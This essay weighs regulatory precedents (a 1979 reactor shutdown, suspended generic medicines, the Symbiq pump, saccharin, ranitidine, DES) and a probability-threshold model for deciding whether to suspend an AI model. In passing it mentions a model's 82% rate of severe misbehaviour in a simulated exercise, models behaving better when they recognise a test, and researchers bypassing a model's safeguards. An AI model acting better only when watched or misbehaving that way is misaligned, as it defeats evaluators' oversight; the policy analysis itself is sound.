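On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down within 48 hours, although no pipe had burst and no earthquake had struck. It did so because the engineering firm Stone and Webster had used a faulty computer program in designing the plants. The program underestimated how much an earthquake would strain some of the pipes.

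An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down at the same time, and both motions can load the same pipe. The program calculated the two loads separately and then added them with their plus and minus signs, so opposite loads cancelled out. For example, a sideways load of 10 on a pipe support and a vertical load of −8 would total 2. But this kind of calculation does not track when each load peaks, so engineers cannot assume from it that the loads will cancel. They should either add the sizes, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives about 12.8.

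In October 1978, Stone and Webster's engineers were reviewing pipes at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania for another reason when a newer program predicted much higher stresses than the old one. The plant's owner told the NRC that month about a design error in some pipework, and mentioned in December that the two programs differed. According to the NRC (1979), its staff asked repeatedly for the reason but could not determine it without seeing the computer runs. They learned the cause at a meeting on 8 March and found out the next day that the program had affected four other reactors. They spent the following three days going through calculations in the firm's Boston offices. The NRC issued the orders five days after learning the cause, more than four months after the owner's first report.

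The staff had found excessive pipe stresses even for earthquakes that might plausibly happen during the plants' lifetimes. Some of the affected pipes held the reactor's cooling water, and others belonged to systems needed to shut the plant down safely if that water escaped. A single earthquake could therefore cause an accident and disable the protection against it.

Denton (1979), the head of the NRC's reactor office, based his orders for the two reactors at the Surry plant in Virginia partly on the detailed review of Beaver Valley, because Stone and Webster had used the same version of the program for both plants and expected similar problems. He concluded, without estimating how likely an earthquake was, that the error might have compromised several safety systems at once and that public health and safety required an immediate shutdown. The owner could ask for a hearing within 20 days but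 had to keep the reactors shut down in the meantime.

Denton also set conditions for ending the suspension. The owner had to recalculate the stresses with a program without the error, then correct any pipes or supports that did not meet the engineering code. The order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no comparable list of conditions.

Stone and Webster's representatives told Congress that milder measures would have been safe enough. The NRC (1979) objected to three of them in a letter to Representative John Dingell. Running the reactors at lower power would not reduce the pressure and temperature in the pipes, so it would not make an accident less likely. Watching for earthquakes would not work because nobody could forecast them well enough. Extra staff might help after an earthquake but would not make the pipes any stronger.

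The order covered five reactors but stopped at most three that were running, because Beaver Valley's owner had already shut that plant down on 9 March and one of the Surry reactors was closed for repairs. The five shutdowns still took about 4 gigawatts of power offline, according to Devanney in *without regard to economic and social*, a blog post critical of the NRC.

Engineers then had to repeat more than 200 computer runs. The NRC expected that, at best, the first plant would restart at the end of April and the last in late May or early June. On 6 June, Surry was still shut and the NRC was waiting for its owner to submit the new results. The NRC also asked other operators whether they had made similar errors. Early replies suggested that about two dozen plants had used some version of the method, half of them extensively. The NRC required plans for rechecking those designs and upgrading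 equipment where necessary.

A magnitude 4.0 earthquake shook Maine Yankee, one of the five plants, that spring but did no damage. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* joked that the NRC had for once guessed right, but the earthquake was too weak to show whether the pipes would have survived a serious one.

### Medicines with unreliable studies

European regulators have also suspended products because the evidence for them could no longer be trusted, without any sign that the products were dangerous. To sell a generic medicine, a company usually has to show that the medicine produces the same levels of the drug in the blood as the original. In May 2014 French inspectors visited a site in Hyderabad where an Indian company, GVK Biosciences, ran such studies for drug makers. They found that staff had been falsifying volunteers' heart recordings for at least five years.

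The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 1,000 medicines tested at the site, counting each strength and form separately. More than 300 had enough support from other studies to stay on the market. In January 2015 the agency recommended suspending about 700 others until their makers supplied reliable data. It confirmed the recommendation in May after several companies asked it to re-examine the decision, and the European Commission made the suspensions binding from August.

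The agency said it had no evidence that any of these medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. GVK argued that the heart recordings had no bearing on how much of a drug reached the blood. That may well be true, but the agency concluded that so many staff had falsified records for so long that it could not trust the site's other work. Without trustworthy studies, the companies had not met a basic condition for selling their products. India's government thought the response so excessive that it postponed trade talks with the EU.

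The suspensions took effect about 15 months after the inspection, which seems reasonable given that most of the medicines probably worked. National authorities could temporarily keep a medicine on the market if patients could not easily replace it, and its manufacturer then had 12 months to provide new data. Without this exception, a fault in the paperwork might have deprived some patients of a treatment that probably worked.

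### The Symbiq infusion pump

The Symbiq pump, made by Hospira, delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate. In 2015 Hospira and an independent security researcher confirmed that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose, so that a patient could receive too much or too little of a critical drug.

On 31 July, based on the demonstration, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using Symbiq and switch to other pumps. Neither the agency nor Hospira knew of anyone who had gained unauthorized access to a pump in a hospital, or of any patient harmed as a result.

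The warning was only advice, so hospitals could continue to use the pump. The FDA suggested that hospitals needing time to replace it disconnect it from the network. This would remove the risk of an attack, which nobody had yet carried out, but it would create a small risk of dosing errors because staff would have to update the pump's list of drugs and dose limits by hand. Hospira had already stopped making Symbiq for unrelated reasons, so the advice cost the company less than it would have for a current product.

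### How well the cases match AI test results

The EPA could convert a dose of DCPA in rats into a limit for people by dividing by ten twice. These factors of ten are rough conventions, but toxicologists had settled on them long before AMVAC's study, so neither the EPA nor AMVAC could choose a number to suit the result. AI evaluators have no such convention for converting Mythos 5's 82% rate of severe misbehaviour in a simulated exercise into a rate in ordinary use.

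This need not rule out acting on AI tests, because Train had no reliable conversion in the 1970s either. He did not determine a safe dose of aldrin or predict how many people would get cancer. But he could rely on broad scientific agreement that chemicals that cause tumours in rodents often cause them in people, and on measurements showing that nearly everyone was exposed. The rule can fail for a particular substance, as it did for saccharin, but the EPA's critics had to argue against a large body of earlier research.

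For AI, the evidence of exposure is often better than Train's. A company that hosts a model knows how many people use it and has records of much of what they do. But a high test score is weaker evidence of danger to people than a tumour in a mouse, and will remain so until researchers have compared many more test results with what happens in practice. In biology, models that scored high on written tests did not clearly improve novices' performance in the laboratory.

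AI testing also lacks an accepted protocol. The EPA could tell AMVAC which thyroid study to run and reject submissions that fell short, whereas two AI teams can test the same model for the same danger with different tasks, tools and graders without breaking any agreed rule. An AI model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with rats. Accepted methods can still produce mistakes. One early laboratory test of the heartburn drug ranitidine helped create the contaminant it was meant to detect, but chemists who know exactly what a laboratory did can find an error like that fairly quickly.

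The reactor case suggests how such standards develop. According to the NRC, when the government first reviewed the five plants, it had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads, and design firms did it in different ways. From 1974, the agency's staff worked with a national laboratory on a set of piping problems with verified answers, which they could then use to check a company's program. Researchers might be able to check AI evaluators in a similar way, by training models with known hidden faults and seeing which evaluators' tests find them.

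In an argument similar to Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, Shell said that a suspension would achieve nothing because farmers would replace aldrin with heptachlor, which caused the same tumours in mice. The D.C. Circuit replied that the law does not require an agency to address every hazard at once. The judges also had figures showing that the substitution would be incomplete, since only about 1.5 million extra pounds of heptachlor and chlordane would be available for corn, compared with 7.6 million pounds of aldrin. The supply of AI models is seldom limited in this way, so the ruling does not show that suspending one of several equivalent models would make anyone safer. It is still a good answer to a company that argues its product should be exempt because other companies' products are just as dangerous.

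The pesticide cases also depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Train could act on disputed mouse studies because Congress already required manufacturers to show that their products deserved a licence. European regulators could likewise suspend medicines without finding any harm, because a company needs proof to sell a medicine at all. Most AI developers do not need a licence to release a model. A government that adopted the phrase "imminent hazard" for AI without also putting this burden of proof on developers would have a much weaker power to suspend models.

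If a developer discovered a long-standing error in its safety tests, the reactor orders would be a useful model, since they required the owners to redo the calculations and fix whatever failed. If an evaluator had fabricated results, the European medicines case would be a closer match. Evidence about a model's propensities is more like the rodent studies, because both require people to infer what will happen in ordinary life from results in an artificial setting.

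The Symbiq pump is the closest match to a safeguard failure. The researcher tested the product itself, so there was no need to extrapolate from animals. Harm required an attacker, and no attack was known. Much the same was true when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. But an intruder who controlled a pump could injure the patient attached to it, whereas the people who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards got help that, by Anthropic's account, weaker models would also have given. Hospitals could also replace their pumps one at a time, keeping each in use until a substitute was ready, while Fable 5's users lost their model in a single evening.

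## How often early action was mistaken, and what waiting cost

The regulators who stopped aldrin, DCPA and the Symbiq pump may have prevented injuries, but nobody can count the people who would otherwise have been hurt. A decision is easier to judge if the product stayed in use, or if enough people had already used it for researchers to follow them. Saccharin stayed on sale for decades after the US government tried to ban it, and millions of people had taken the heartburn drug ranitidine before pharmacies stopped selling it.

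### Saccharin

Companies have sold saccharin since 1900, and in 1977 it was the only artificial sweetener Americans could buy. That April, the FDA proposed banning it from food, mainly diet drinks. *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), a draft review for California's environmental agency, reports that a Canadian study had just confirmed two earlier findings that saccharin caused cancer in animals. The FDA had little choice, because a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, bars from the market any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits.

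*Saccharin Risks*, a chapter of a 1977 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined three experiments in which researchers fed saccharin to rats and to their offspring. Bladder cancer became more common in the offspring, especially the males. The highest dose was 5% of the diet, equivalent to a person drinking 800 diet drinks a day. Researchers use such high doses because a test with about 100 animals can easily miss a cancer that affects one in a thousand. They raise the dose until they would expect a carcinogen to cause cancer in at least a tenth of the animals.

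Saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens anyone had found in rats. Tests in hamsters and monkeys found no cancer, but they were less demanding than the rat tests. Studies of people found no clear link either, though they were too weak to be reassuring. One followed British diabetics, who tend to use more saccharin than other people, and recorded four deaths from bladder cancer, compared with an expected 5.8. Because so many Americans consumed saccharin, estimates of the harm still ranged up to several thousand cancers a year. According to the assessment, such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

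The public revolted at the prospect of losing diet soda (Los Angeles Times, *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*). In November 1977 Congress barred the FDA for 18 months from banning saccharin, ordered more research and required a warning label. It then extended the moratorium several times, including to June 1981 under *Public Law 96-273* (1980). The FDA dropped its proposed ban in 1991.

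By then researchers were working out why the rats got cancer. The leading explanation is that large amounts of sodium saccharin change a rat's urine so that grit containing calcium phosphate forms in it. The grit damages the bladder lining, the cells multiply to repair it, and the constant regrowth eventually produces tumours. Human urine has a different composition, so the same thing should not happen in people. Sodium saccharin also makes the bladder lining grow much faster than other forms of saccharin do, which supports this explanation. All the forms turn into the same ion in urine, so they should have similar effects if saccharin itself were the cause.

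In 2000 the National Toxicology Program took saccharin off the US government's list of likely human carcinogens. Two groups of government scientists had voted to remove it, by 7 to 3 and 6 to 2, but the outside advisers had voted 4 to 3 to keep it. Michael Jacobson, who led the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and had argued against the change, called it a serious mistake in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. Krowech and colleagues thought that nobody had fully proved the explanation that saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats by forming grit in their urine.

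Human studies make it unlikely that saccharin poses a large cancer risk. Two of the biggest and best-designed studies found slightly more bladder cancer in some saccharin users. One found it in men generally, while the other found it in men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day and in certain women who had never smoked. Chance or participants' faulty memory could easily produce this pattern, although a very weak effect could too. Congress removed the warning label in December 2000.

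The FDA's suspicion was reasonable in 1977, because nobody could have known that the rat's bladder was a special case. But the Delaney clause did not let the agency weigh a weak and uncertain risk against the loss of the only artificial sweetener available. Congress's compromise, which was to require a label and more research, now looks like the better choice, but it was risky, because if the highest estimates had been right, leaving saccharin on sale until 2000 would have caused tens of thousands of cancers.

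### Ranitidine

Ranitidine, best known as Zantac, was a heartburn medicine with more than 14 million US prescriptions a year. In the summer of 2019 the FDA learned that an independent laboratory had found that the drug contained NDMA, a contaminant that probably causes cancer in people. The laboratory's method had created some of the NDMA, but the FDA's own tests also found low levels of it. That September the agency warned the public but did not tell patients to stop taking the drug.

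Further tests showed that the problem was in the drug itself. NDMA built up in ranitidine even under normal storage, and faster when it was warm. FDA's *All Ranitidine Products (Zantac)* (2020) reports that the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw every version on 1 April 2020. Many of the agency's samples had contained acceptable amounts of NDMA, but Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, explained that the agency could not know how long or in what conditions any particular packet had been stored.

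Later studies of patients have mostly been reassuring. The largest, *Ranitidine Use and Incident Cancer in a Multinational Cohort* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2023), used the records of nearly 1.2 million people in Europe, North America and Asia. Its main analysis matched 217,406 ranitidine users with the same number of similar people taking related drugs. The ranitidine users had a 4% higher rate of cancer, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 12% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. A smaller Korean study, *Association between ranitidine use with potential NDMA impurities and risk of cancer*, found a 2% lower rate among ranitidine users, with a wider range.

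These results do not rule out a cancer risk from ranitidine. People taking the related medicines developed about 15 cancers per 1,000 each year, so a 12% increase, the top of the plausible range, would add almost two more, a serious harm from a heartburn pill. You and colleagues found higher rates among ranitidine users in the Spanish and Korean databases but not in the two American ones. They followed patients for an average of 2.6 to 5.8 years, depending on the database, but cancers can take decades to appear. The Korean researchers also warned that their follow-up was too short.

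Withdrawing ranitidine was sensible even if the drug turns out to have harmed nobody. The NDMA contamination was real, and the FDA could not tell safe packets from unsafe ones. Patients lost little, because famotidine and similar drugs work as well, according to the University of Minnesota College of Pharmacy's *Reformulated Ranitidine Returns to the U.S. Market After Five-Year Absence*. In November 2025 the FDA approved a new formulation that addresses the NDMA problem (FDA, 2025).

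### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Two cases cannot show how common false alarms are. The best-known attempt to count them is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting to an environmental or health risk. They found 88, most of them from a handful of works on supposed health scares.

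They then checked each accusation against the current science, relying on international expert reviews where these existed. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some measure because it suspected a risk, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
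|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody imposed any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about a remedy with risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. That result depends partly on their definition, under which a case with doubtful evidence can never count as a false alarm. They still class the American cranberry scare of 1959 as undecided more than fifty years later, and ranitidine would be undecided by the same standard.

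In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized an earlier version of the review for classifying risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He said it sometimes treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, such as a guess about how much contaminated soil children swallow. He argued that someone using the criteria this way could classify even a nonexistent risk as real.

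There is also reason to suspect the review of bias, because it appeared in a series, *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume contained only cases where governments had ignored a warning. Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry's habit of manufacturing doubt may explain why so many accusations of overreaction failed. Their sympathies are clear, but they published their verdict on every case and acknowledged that other researchers might classify some differently. The first volume's editors had also asked industry for examples of false alarms and received none they considered suitable.

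Even if every verdict is right, the four false alarms among the 88 cases don't show how often early action is mistaken. Twenty-four of the cases led to no regulation or concerned a different question, and the four false alarms are 6% of the remaining 64. If all 32 undecided cases also proved to be false alarms, the share would rise to 56%. Each case was listed because somebody had already called it a mistake, so the 88 are not a fair sample of early decisions. A full list would include many regulations that nobody disputed.

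The four false alarms don't closely resemble a suspension either. In one, the Department of Agriculture planned for more corn to be planted in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been in 1970. In another, the FDA was slow to let food companies kill germs with radiation. That case did include a withdrawal. In 1968 the agency stopped allowing irradiated canned bacon after finding that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In a third, saccharin stayed on sale with a label.

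Swine flu, the remaining case, was the only one in which early action killed people. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. Because the virus resembled the 1918 virus, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped after about 40 million vaccinations, when doctors began reporting a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

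Ford's advisers underestimated the risk of their precaution, which meant giving a new vaccine to millions of healthy people. The nitrite case went better. American regulators feared that nitrites in cured meat might lead to cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the regulators told bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C to block the reaction that produces the suspected carcinogens. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of them.

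### How well rodent tests predict cancer in people

Researchers can also estimate how often an alarm is false by comparing the results of rodent cancer tests with what is known about people. Nearly every chemical known to cause cancer in humans also causes it in at least one animal species when properly tested, so a real carcinogen is unlikely to pass every animal test.

The share of positive results that are correct is harder to estimate. Roughly half the chemicals given long-term rodent tests caused tumours. Assuming the tests catch every human carcinogen, if 10% of the tested chemicals cause cancer in people at normal exposure levels, then 20% of the positive results are correct, and if 40% do, then 80% are correct. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because few of these chemicals have good human studies, and researchers tend to test the ones they already suspect.

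The size of the danger is even harder to predict. When the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed saccharin, investigators had been able to estimate the human dose for only six carcinogens. For most of those six, potency in rodents roughly matched potency in people. According to a text from the US National Academies, sorting substances into carcinogens and non-carcinogens is also too simple. If saccharin causes a handful of cancers a year, for instance, it is unclear whether the 1977 alarm was false.

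### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that British chemists first made in 1938. The same year a French researcher, Antoine Lacassagne, reported that it caused breast tumours in male mice. From the 1940s American doctors gave it to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1953 a trial in Chicago with about 1,600 women showed that it did not, but some doctors kept prescribing it for almost twenty years.

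In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with vaginal cancer, a disease almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women. That November the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women.

By then, five to ten million Americans had been exposed to it, counting both mothers and the children they were carrying. About one in 1,000 of the daughters developed the rare cancer. Many more had trouble conceiving or carrying a pregnancy to term.

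The mouse tumours were a warning about DES in 1938, but not a conclusive one. Natural oestrogen also caused tumours in mice, and the experiment did not show what a few months of treatment would do to a woman or her unborn child. Nobody who read the early results would have predicted that the patients' daughters would be the ones harmed. *Saccharin Risks* cites DES as a case in which animal tests correctly showed a danger but pointed to the wrong organ. DES caused liver cancer in animals and cancer of the reproductive organs in women.

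The case for stopping became much stronger in 1953, when the Chicago trial showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages. After that, even a small chance of cancer was reason enough not to give it to pregnant women, and the 18 years of delay that followed brought patients no benefit. Yet DES was on the list of 88 alleged false alarms, because critics had complained about the US government's efforts to keep it out of beef. Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk.

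### Why the record is incomplete

Herbst could trace the cancers to DES because they were so rare. If the drug had caused the same number of extra cases of a common disease, such as breast cancer in older women, doctors might never have noticed. Histories of missed dangers are therefore biased towards products with unusual effects, and probably undercount harms that look ordinary.

The same histories make ignored warnings look more persuasive than they were. Researchers writing about DES look back and find Lacassagne's mouse study, but few people search for alarming animal studies of products that turned out to be harmless after regulators took no action. Without those cases, no one can say how often a warning as good as Lacassagne's turns out to be right.

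Banning a product also leaves gaps in the evidence. A ban prevents the injuries that would have proved a real danger, and when the danger was not real, it removes most of the reason to find that out, since the manufacturer has nothing left to sell and nobody new is using the product. By contrast, Congress kept saccharin on the market and ordered research on it. Its makers had a business to defend, and continued public use supplied decades of evidence. If the FDA had banned saccharin in 1977, Hansen and Tickner might well have listed it as undecided, or as a real risk.

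Confirmed successes and confirmed false alarms are both rarer than they should be, and it isn't clear which shortage is greater. That uncertainty undermines confident claims on either side. Hansen and Tickner cannot infer that false alarms were rare because only four were confirmed, and a long list of complaints is not enough for their opponents to conclude that there were many.

### Using the record to judge an AI model

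These cases are not a basis for estimating the probability that an alarming result about an AI model is false. Regulators chose most of them for their own reasons, the evidence came mainly from toxicology, and the verdicts often took decades. An official who argues for suspending a model because only four of 88 alarms were false is misusing this history, as is a developer who cites saccharin as proof that tests exaggerate.

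The history is more useful for judging how much harm an error would do, which depends partly on whether people have a substitute. Patients who lost ranitidine could take famotidine the same day, but people who wanted a sugar-free drink in 1977 had no replacement for saccharin. If an AI model is suspended, customers who use it to answer questions may be able to switch to a rival quickly, but those who have spent months building software around it will not. The swine flu case shows that a precaution needs as much scrutiny as the danger. For an AI model, that means checking whether the systems people would use instead are any safer.

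AI developers can keep testing a model after suspending it, but researchers cannot give a withdrawn drug to thousands of patients to see what happens. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with its rivals while Fable 5 was offline. A false alarm about what a model can do may therefore be discovered in days, compared with 23 years for saccharin.

Experiments on a suspended model cannot show whether people would have misused it. When a model stays in service and a criminal uses it, the criminal has no reason to tell investigators which model it was, so some missed dangers may never be traced to a model. Developers also replace their models so often that a company may lose interest in an old suspension within months, much as manufacturers lose interest in banned chemicals. Whoever orders a suspension could make the decision easier to judge later by writing down beforehand what harm they expect and how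 likely they think it is, and by requiring the developer to keep the model and its records available for study.

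## Deciding how much evidence is enough

An official who has estimated how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do still has to decide whether those estimates justify a suspension. Economists, doctors and judges have studied decisions in which either acting or waiting could be a mistake, and they have arrived at similar rules. Under these rules, it is better to act once the probability of the danger passes a threshold, which depends on the losses that acting would cause and the harm it would prevent.

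### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *H* the harm to expect from each week of use if it is. A suspension prevents a share *s* of that harm. The rest happens anyway, for instance because attackers switch to another model. On average, a week's suspension therefore prevents harm worth *p* × *H* × *s*. It costs *C*, which is everything that users, the developer and others lose in a week without the model, whether or not the danger is real. The suspension is worthwhile as long as

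p × H × s > C

Dividing both sides by *H* × *s* gives the threshold, the probability at which a suspension just pays for itself:

p* = C / (H × s)

Doctors have a rule like this for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. The version given by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, uses the same formula as the one for suspension, with treatment in place of suspension. The threshold is the harm done by the treatment, divided by the product of the disease's harm and the share of that harm the treatment prevents.

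Judges face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial settles the case. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that the judge should minimise "the costs of being mistaken". The judge should multiply the probability that refusing the injunction is wrong by the harm that mistake would cause, do the same for granting it, and grant the injunction if the first result is larger.

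Posner counts the defendant's loss only if the injunction proves to be a mistake. That makes sense in a dispute between two companies, since a defendant who loses at trial had no right to what it lost under the order. But a model's customers lose their service even when the danger is real, and most of them have done nothing wrong, so *C* should count in full.

### An invented example

Suppose that suspending a model costs $100 million a week. If the danger is real, there is a 1% chance each week of a $50 billion loss, so *H* is $500 million. A suspension would prevent 80% of that harm. The threshold is 100 / (500 × 0.8), or 25%.

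Suppose also that 2% of models like this one are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. A flagged model therefore has a 24.6% chance (16 in 65) of being dangerous, just below the threshold.

As with graders that search transcripts for rare misbehaviour, false alarms outnumber real findings here because most of the models are safe.

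| Evidence | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% |
| One positive test | 24.6% |
| Two positive tests, independent of each other | 84% |
| One positive test and one independent negative test | 6% |

The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on how often the test wrongly flags safe models. A single positive result would mean a 62% chance of danger if the test wrongly flagged 1% of safe models, but only a 14% chance if it wrongly flagged 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains how testers could estimate both this rate and how often the test catches a real danger. They can measure the second by trying the test on a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability. Developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Measuring how often the test flags an acceptable model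 is harder still.

An impressive attack may be very weak evidence of danger, so judging it requires knowing how often it succeeds against both unsafe and acceptable models. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. If the probability of danger was 2% before the test, a successful attack would raise it to only 2.1%.

A failed test can even be reassuring. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of a set of prompts. In 520 prompts, it would average about five harmful answers at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. By Kaur's figures, seeing exactly one favours the lower rate by about seven to one. But when the question is whether a model can do something at all, one success that other testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive.

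### Tests that share mistakes

The jump from 24.6% to 84% depends on the second test being independent of the first. Suppose both teams use the same faulty grader, so that a model that failed the first test has a 90% chance of failing the second if it is dangerous and a 50% chance, instead of 5%, if it is safe. A second failure would then raise the probability that the model is dangerous to only 37%. A pass would still lower it to about 6%, because a dangerous model would rarely pass.

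Kaur warns against counting every prompt as a separate test. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the model's last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Fixed sets of prompts have a similar problem, because many of the prompts paraphrase one another. If a set of 520 prompts consists of groups of 25, and results within each group are modestly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the set contains about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

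### Rival and open-weight models

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a suspension prevents less harm and the threshold rises. In the example, reducing *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the threshold to 50%. The threshold reaches 100% when *s* is 0.2, and below that no test result could justify suspending only this model. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, *s* was close to zero for that bypass. Freely available open-weight models can keep *s* low indefinitely.

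Good substitutes also reduce *C*, because honest customers can switch too. If substitutes halved both *s* and *C* in the example, the threshold would still be 25%. But *s* may fall further than *C*, since attackers can often switch faster than companies that have built software around the model.

When a model misbehaves on its own, *s* may stay high even if rival models are equally capable. Suspending a model that breaks into other people's systems, for example, stops those break-ins unless its customers move to another model with the same tendency.

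A joint suspension could stop attackers from switching to another model. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one advanced model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should also pause work on similar models and restrict access to those already in use. But customers would then have no similar model to switch to either. If a joint suspension restored *s* to 0.8 but tripled the weekly cost to $300 million, the threshold would be 75%. It therefore needs strong evidence or a much larger danger. It would also fail if one of the similar models had open weights, which is why Alaga and Schuett want participating developers not to release the weights of their most advanced models.

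### The value of a short pause

At 24.6%, the rule narrowly favours leaving the model on, but officials would be foolish to stop there when another test could change their decision. Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat; above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once; and between them, it is best to test first. According to a National Academies text, a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. In its example, a patient would have a 98% chance of disease after an abnormal exercise test and a 76% chance after a normal one, so many doctors would skip the test.

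For the invented AI test, the lower threshold is about 2% and the upper one about 61%. Outside that range, a single retest could not change what officials should do.

Suppose repairing the model would take ten weeks, while an independent retest would take one week and cost almost nothing. Officials who have seen one positive result have four main choices.

| Choice | Expected benefit minus cost over ten weeks |
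|---|---|
| Leave the model on without retesting | $0 |
| Suspend it for all ten weeks without retesting | −$15 million |
| Suspend it for a week, retest, and continue only if the result is positive | $496 million |
| Leave it on for a week, retest, and suspend it only if the result is positive | $498 million |

Almost all the benefit comes from the retest. About 77% of the time, the result is negative and customers can use the model for the remaining nine weeks. Otherwise it is positive, and each further week of suspension prevents far more harm than it causes.

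On these figures, turning the model off during the retest costs only about $1.5 million more than it is expected to save, so a small change in circumstances can make the pause worthwhile. If news of a jailbreak has spread and attackers are hurrying to use it before the developer fixes it, the first week might be twice as dangerous as a later one. A one-week pause would then be expected to save about $97 million more than it costs. Keeping the model off longer without new evidence would still lose money.

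Short pauses may also be less disruptive per day than long ones, because many customers can put off a few days' work. The opposite is true for a hospital that relies on the model every hour and has no backup. In both cases, a pause for retesting makes sense only if someone is doing the retest.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the expected gain from putting off an irreversible decision until more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental policy, explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing the forest is worth 140, and by waiting, the owner will learn whether preserving it is worth 320 or only 60. The owner can then choose the better option in either case. Someone who clears the forest today cannot change course if it turns out to have been worth keeping. The quasi-option value exists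 only if the owner learns something by waiting.

An AI developer can usually turn a suspended model back on, but it cannot take back instructions the model has already given an attacker. If attackers get what they need this week, suspending the model next week will not stop them, even if the attack is a year away. *H* should therefore include all later harm that a week of use makes possible. If that doubled *H* in the example, the threshold would fall to 12.5%, and the first positive test would justify a suspension.

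Officials might also consider permanent harm worse than a temporary loss of the same size. The formula used by Djulbegovic and colleagues allows for this by including a weight for how much a patient minds harm from treatment compared with harm from the disease. If officials gave the losses from a suspension half the weight of the harm it prevents, the threshold would also halve. They should not count permanence twice, once in *H* and again in the weight.

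The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while learning more. Gollier and Treich's *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) likewise connects the economic case for precaution with option value. The phrase "status quo" can mislead here, because leaving a deployed model as it is means leaving it on, whereas officials want to preserve their ability to prevent the harm.

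Irreversibility is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A customer who loses a week's work never gets that week back. A more useful test is whether anyone could make up for the loss afterwards. In Posner's case, the plaintiff's loss was irreparable mainly because the defendant was insolvent and probably could not have paid damages. A developer might likewise be unable to pay for a $50 billion disaster, and no payment could make up for deaths.

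The plaintiff in that case had also posted a $5 million bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction proved wrong. A government could similarly promise to compensate a developer for a false alarm. This would spare one company from paying for everyone's protection, though it would shift the cost of the suspension to taxpayers rather than reduce it.

### Unknown probabilities and enormous losses

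In a real dispute, nobody knows *p* or *H* as precisely as the example suggests. If 10% of similar models had the danger instead of 2%, one positive test would put the probability at 64%. If only 0.2% had it, the probability would be 3%. The threshold might be as low as 2.5% if *H* were ten times higher than $500 million, or too high for any evidence to meet if *H* were ten times lower.

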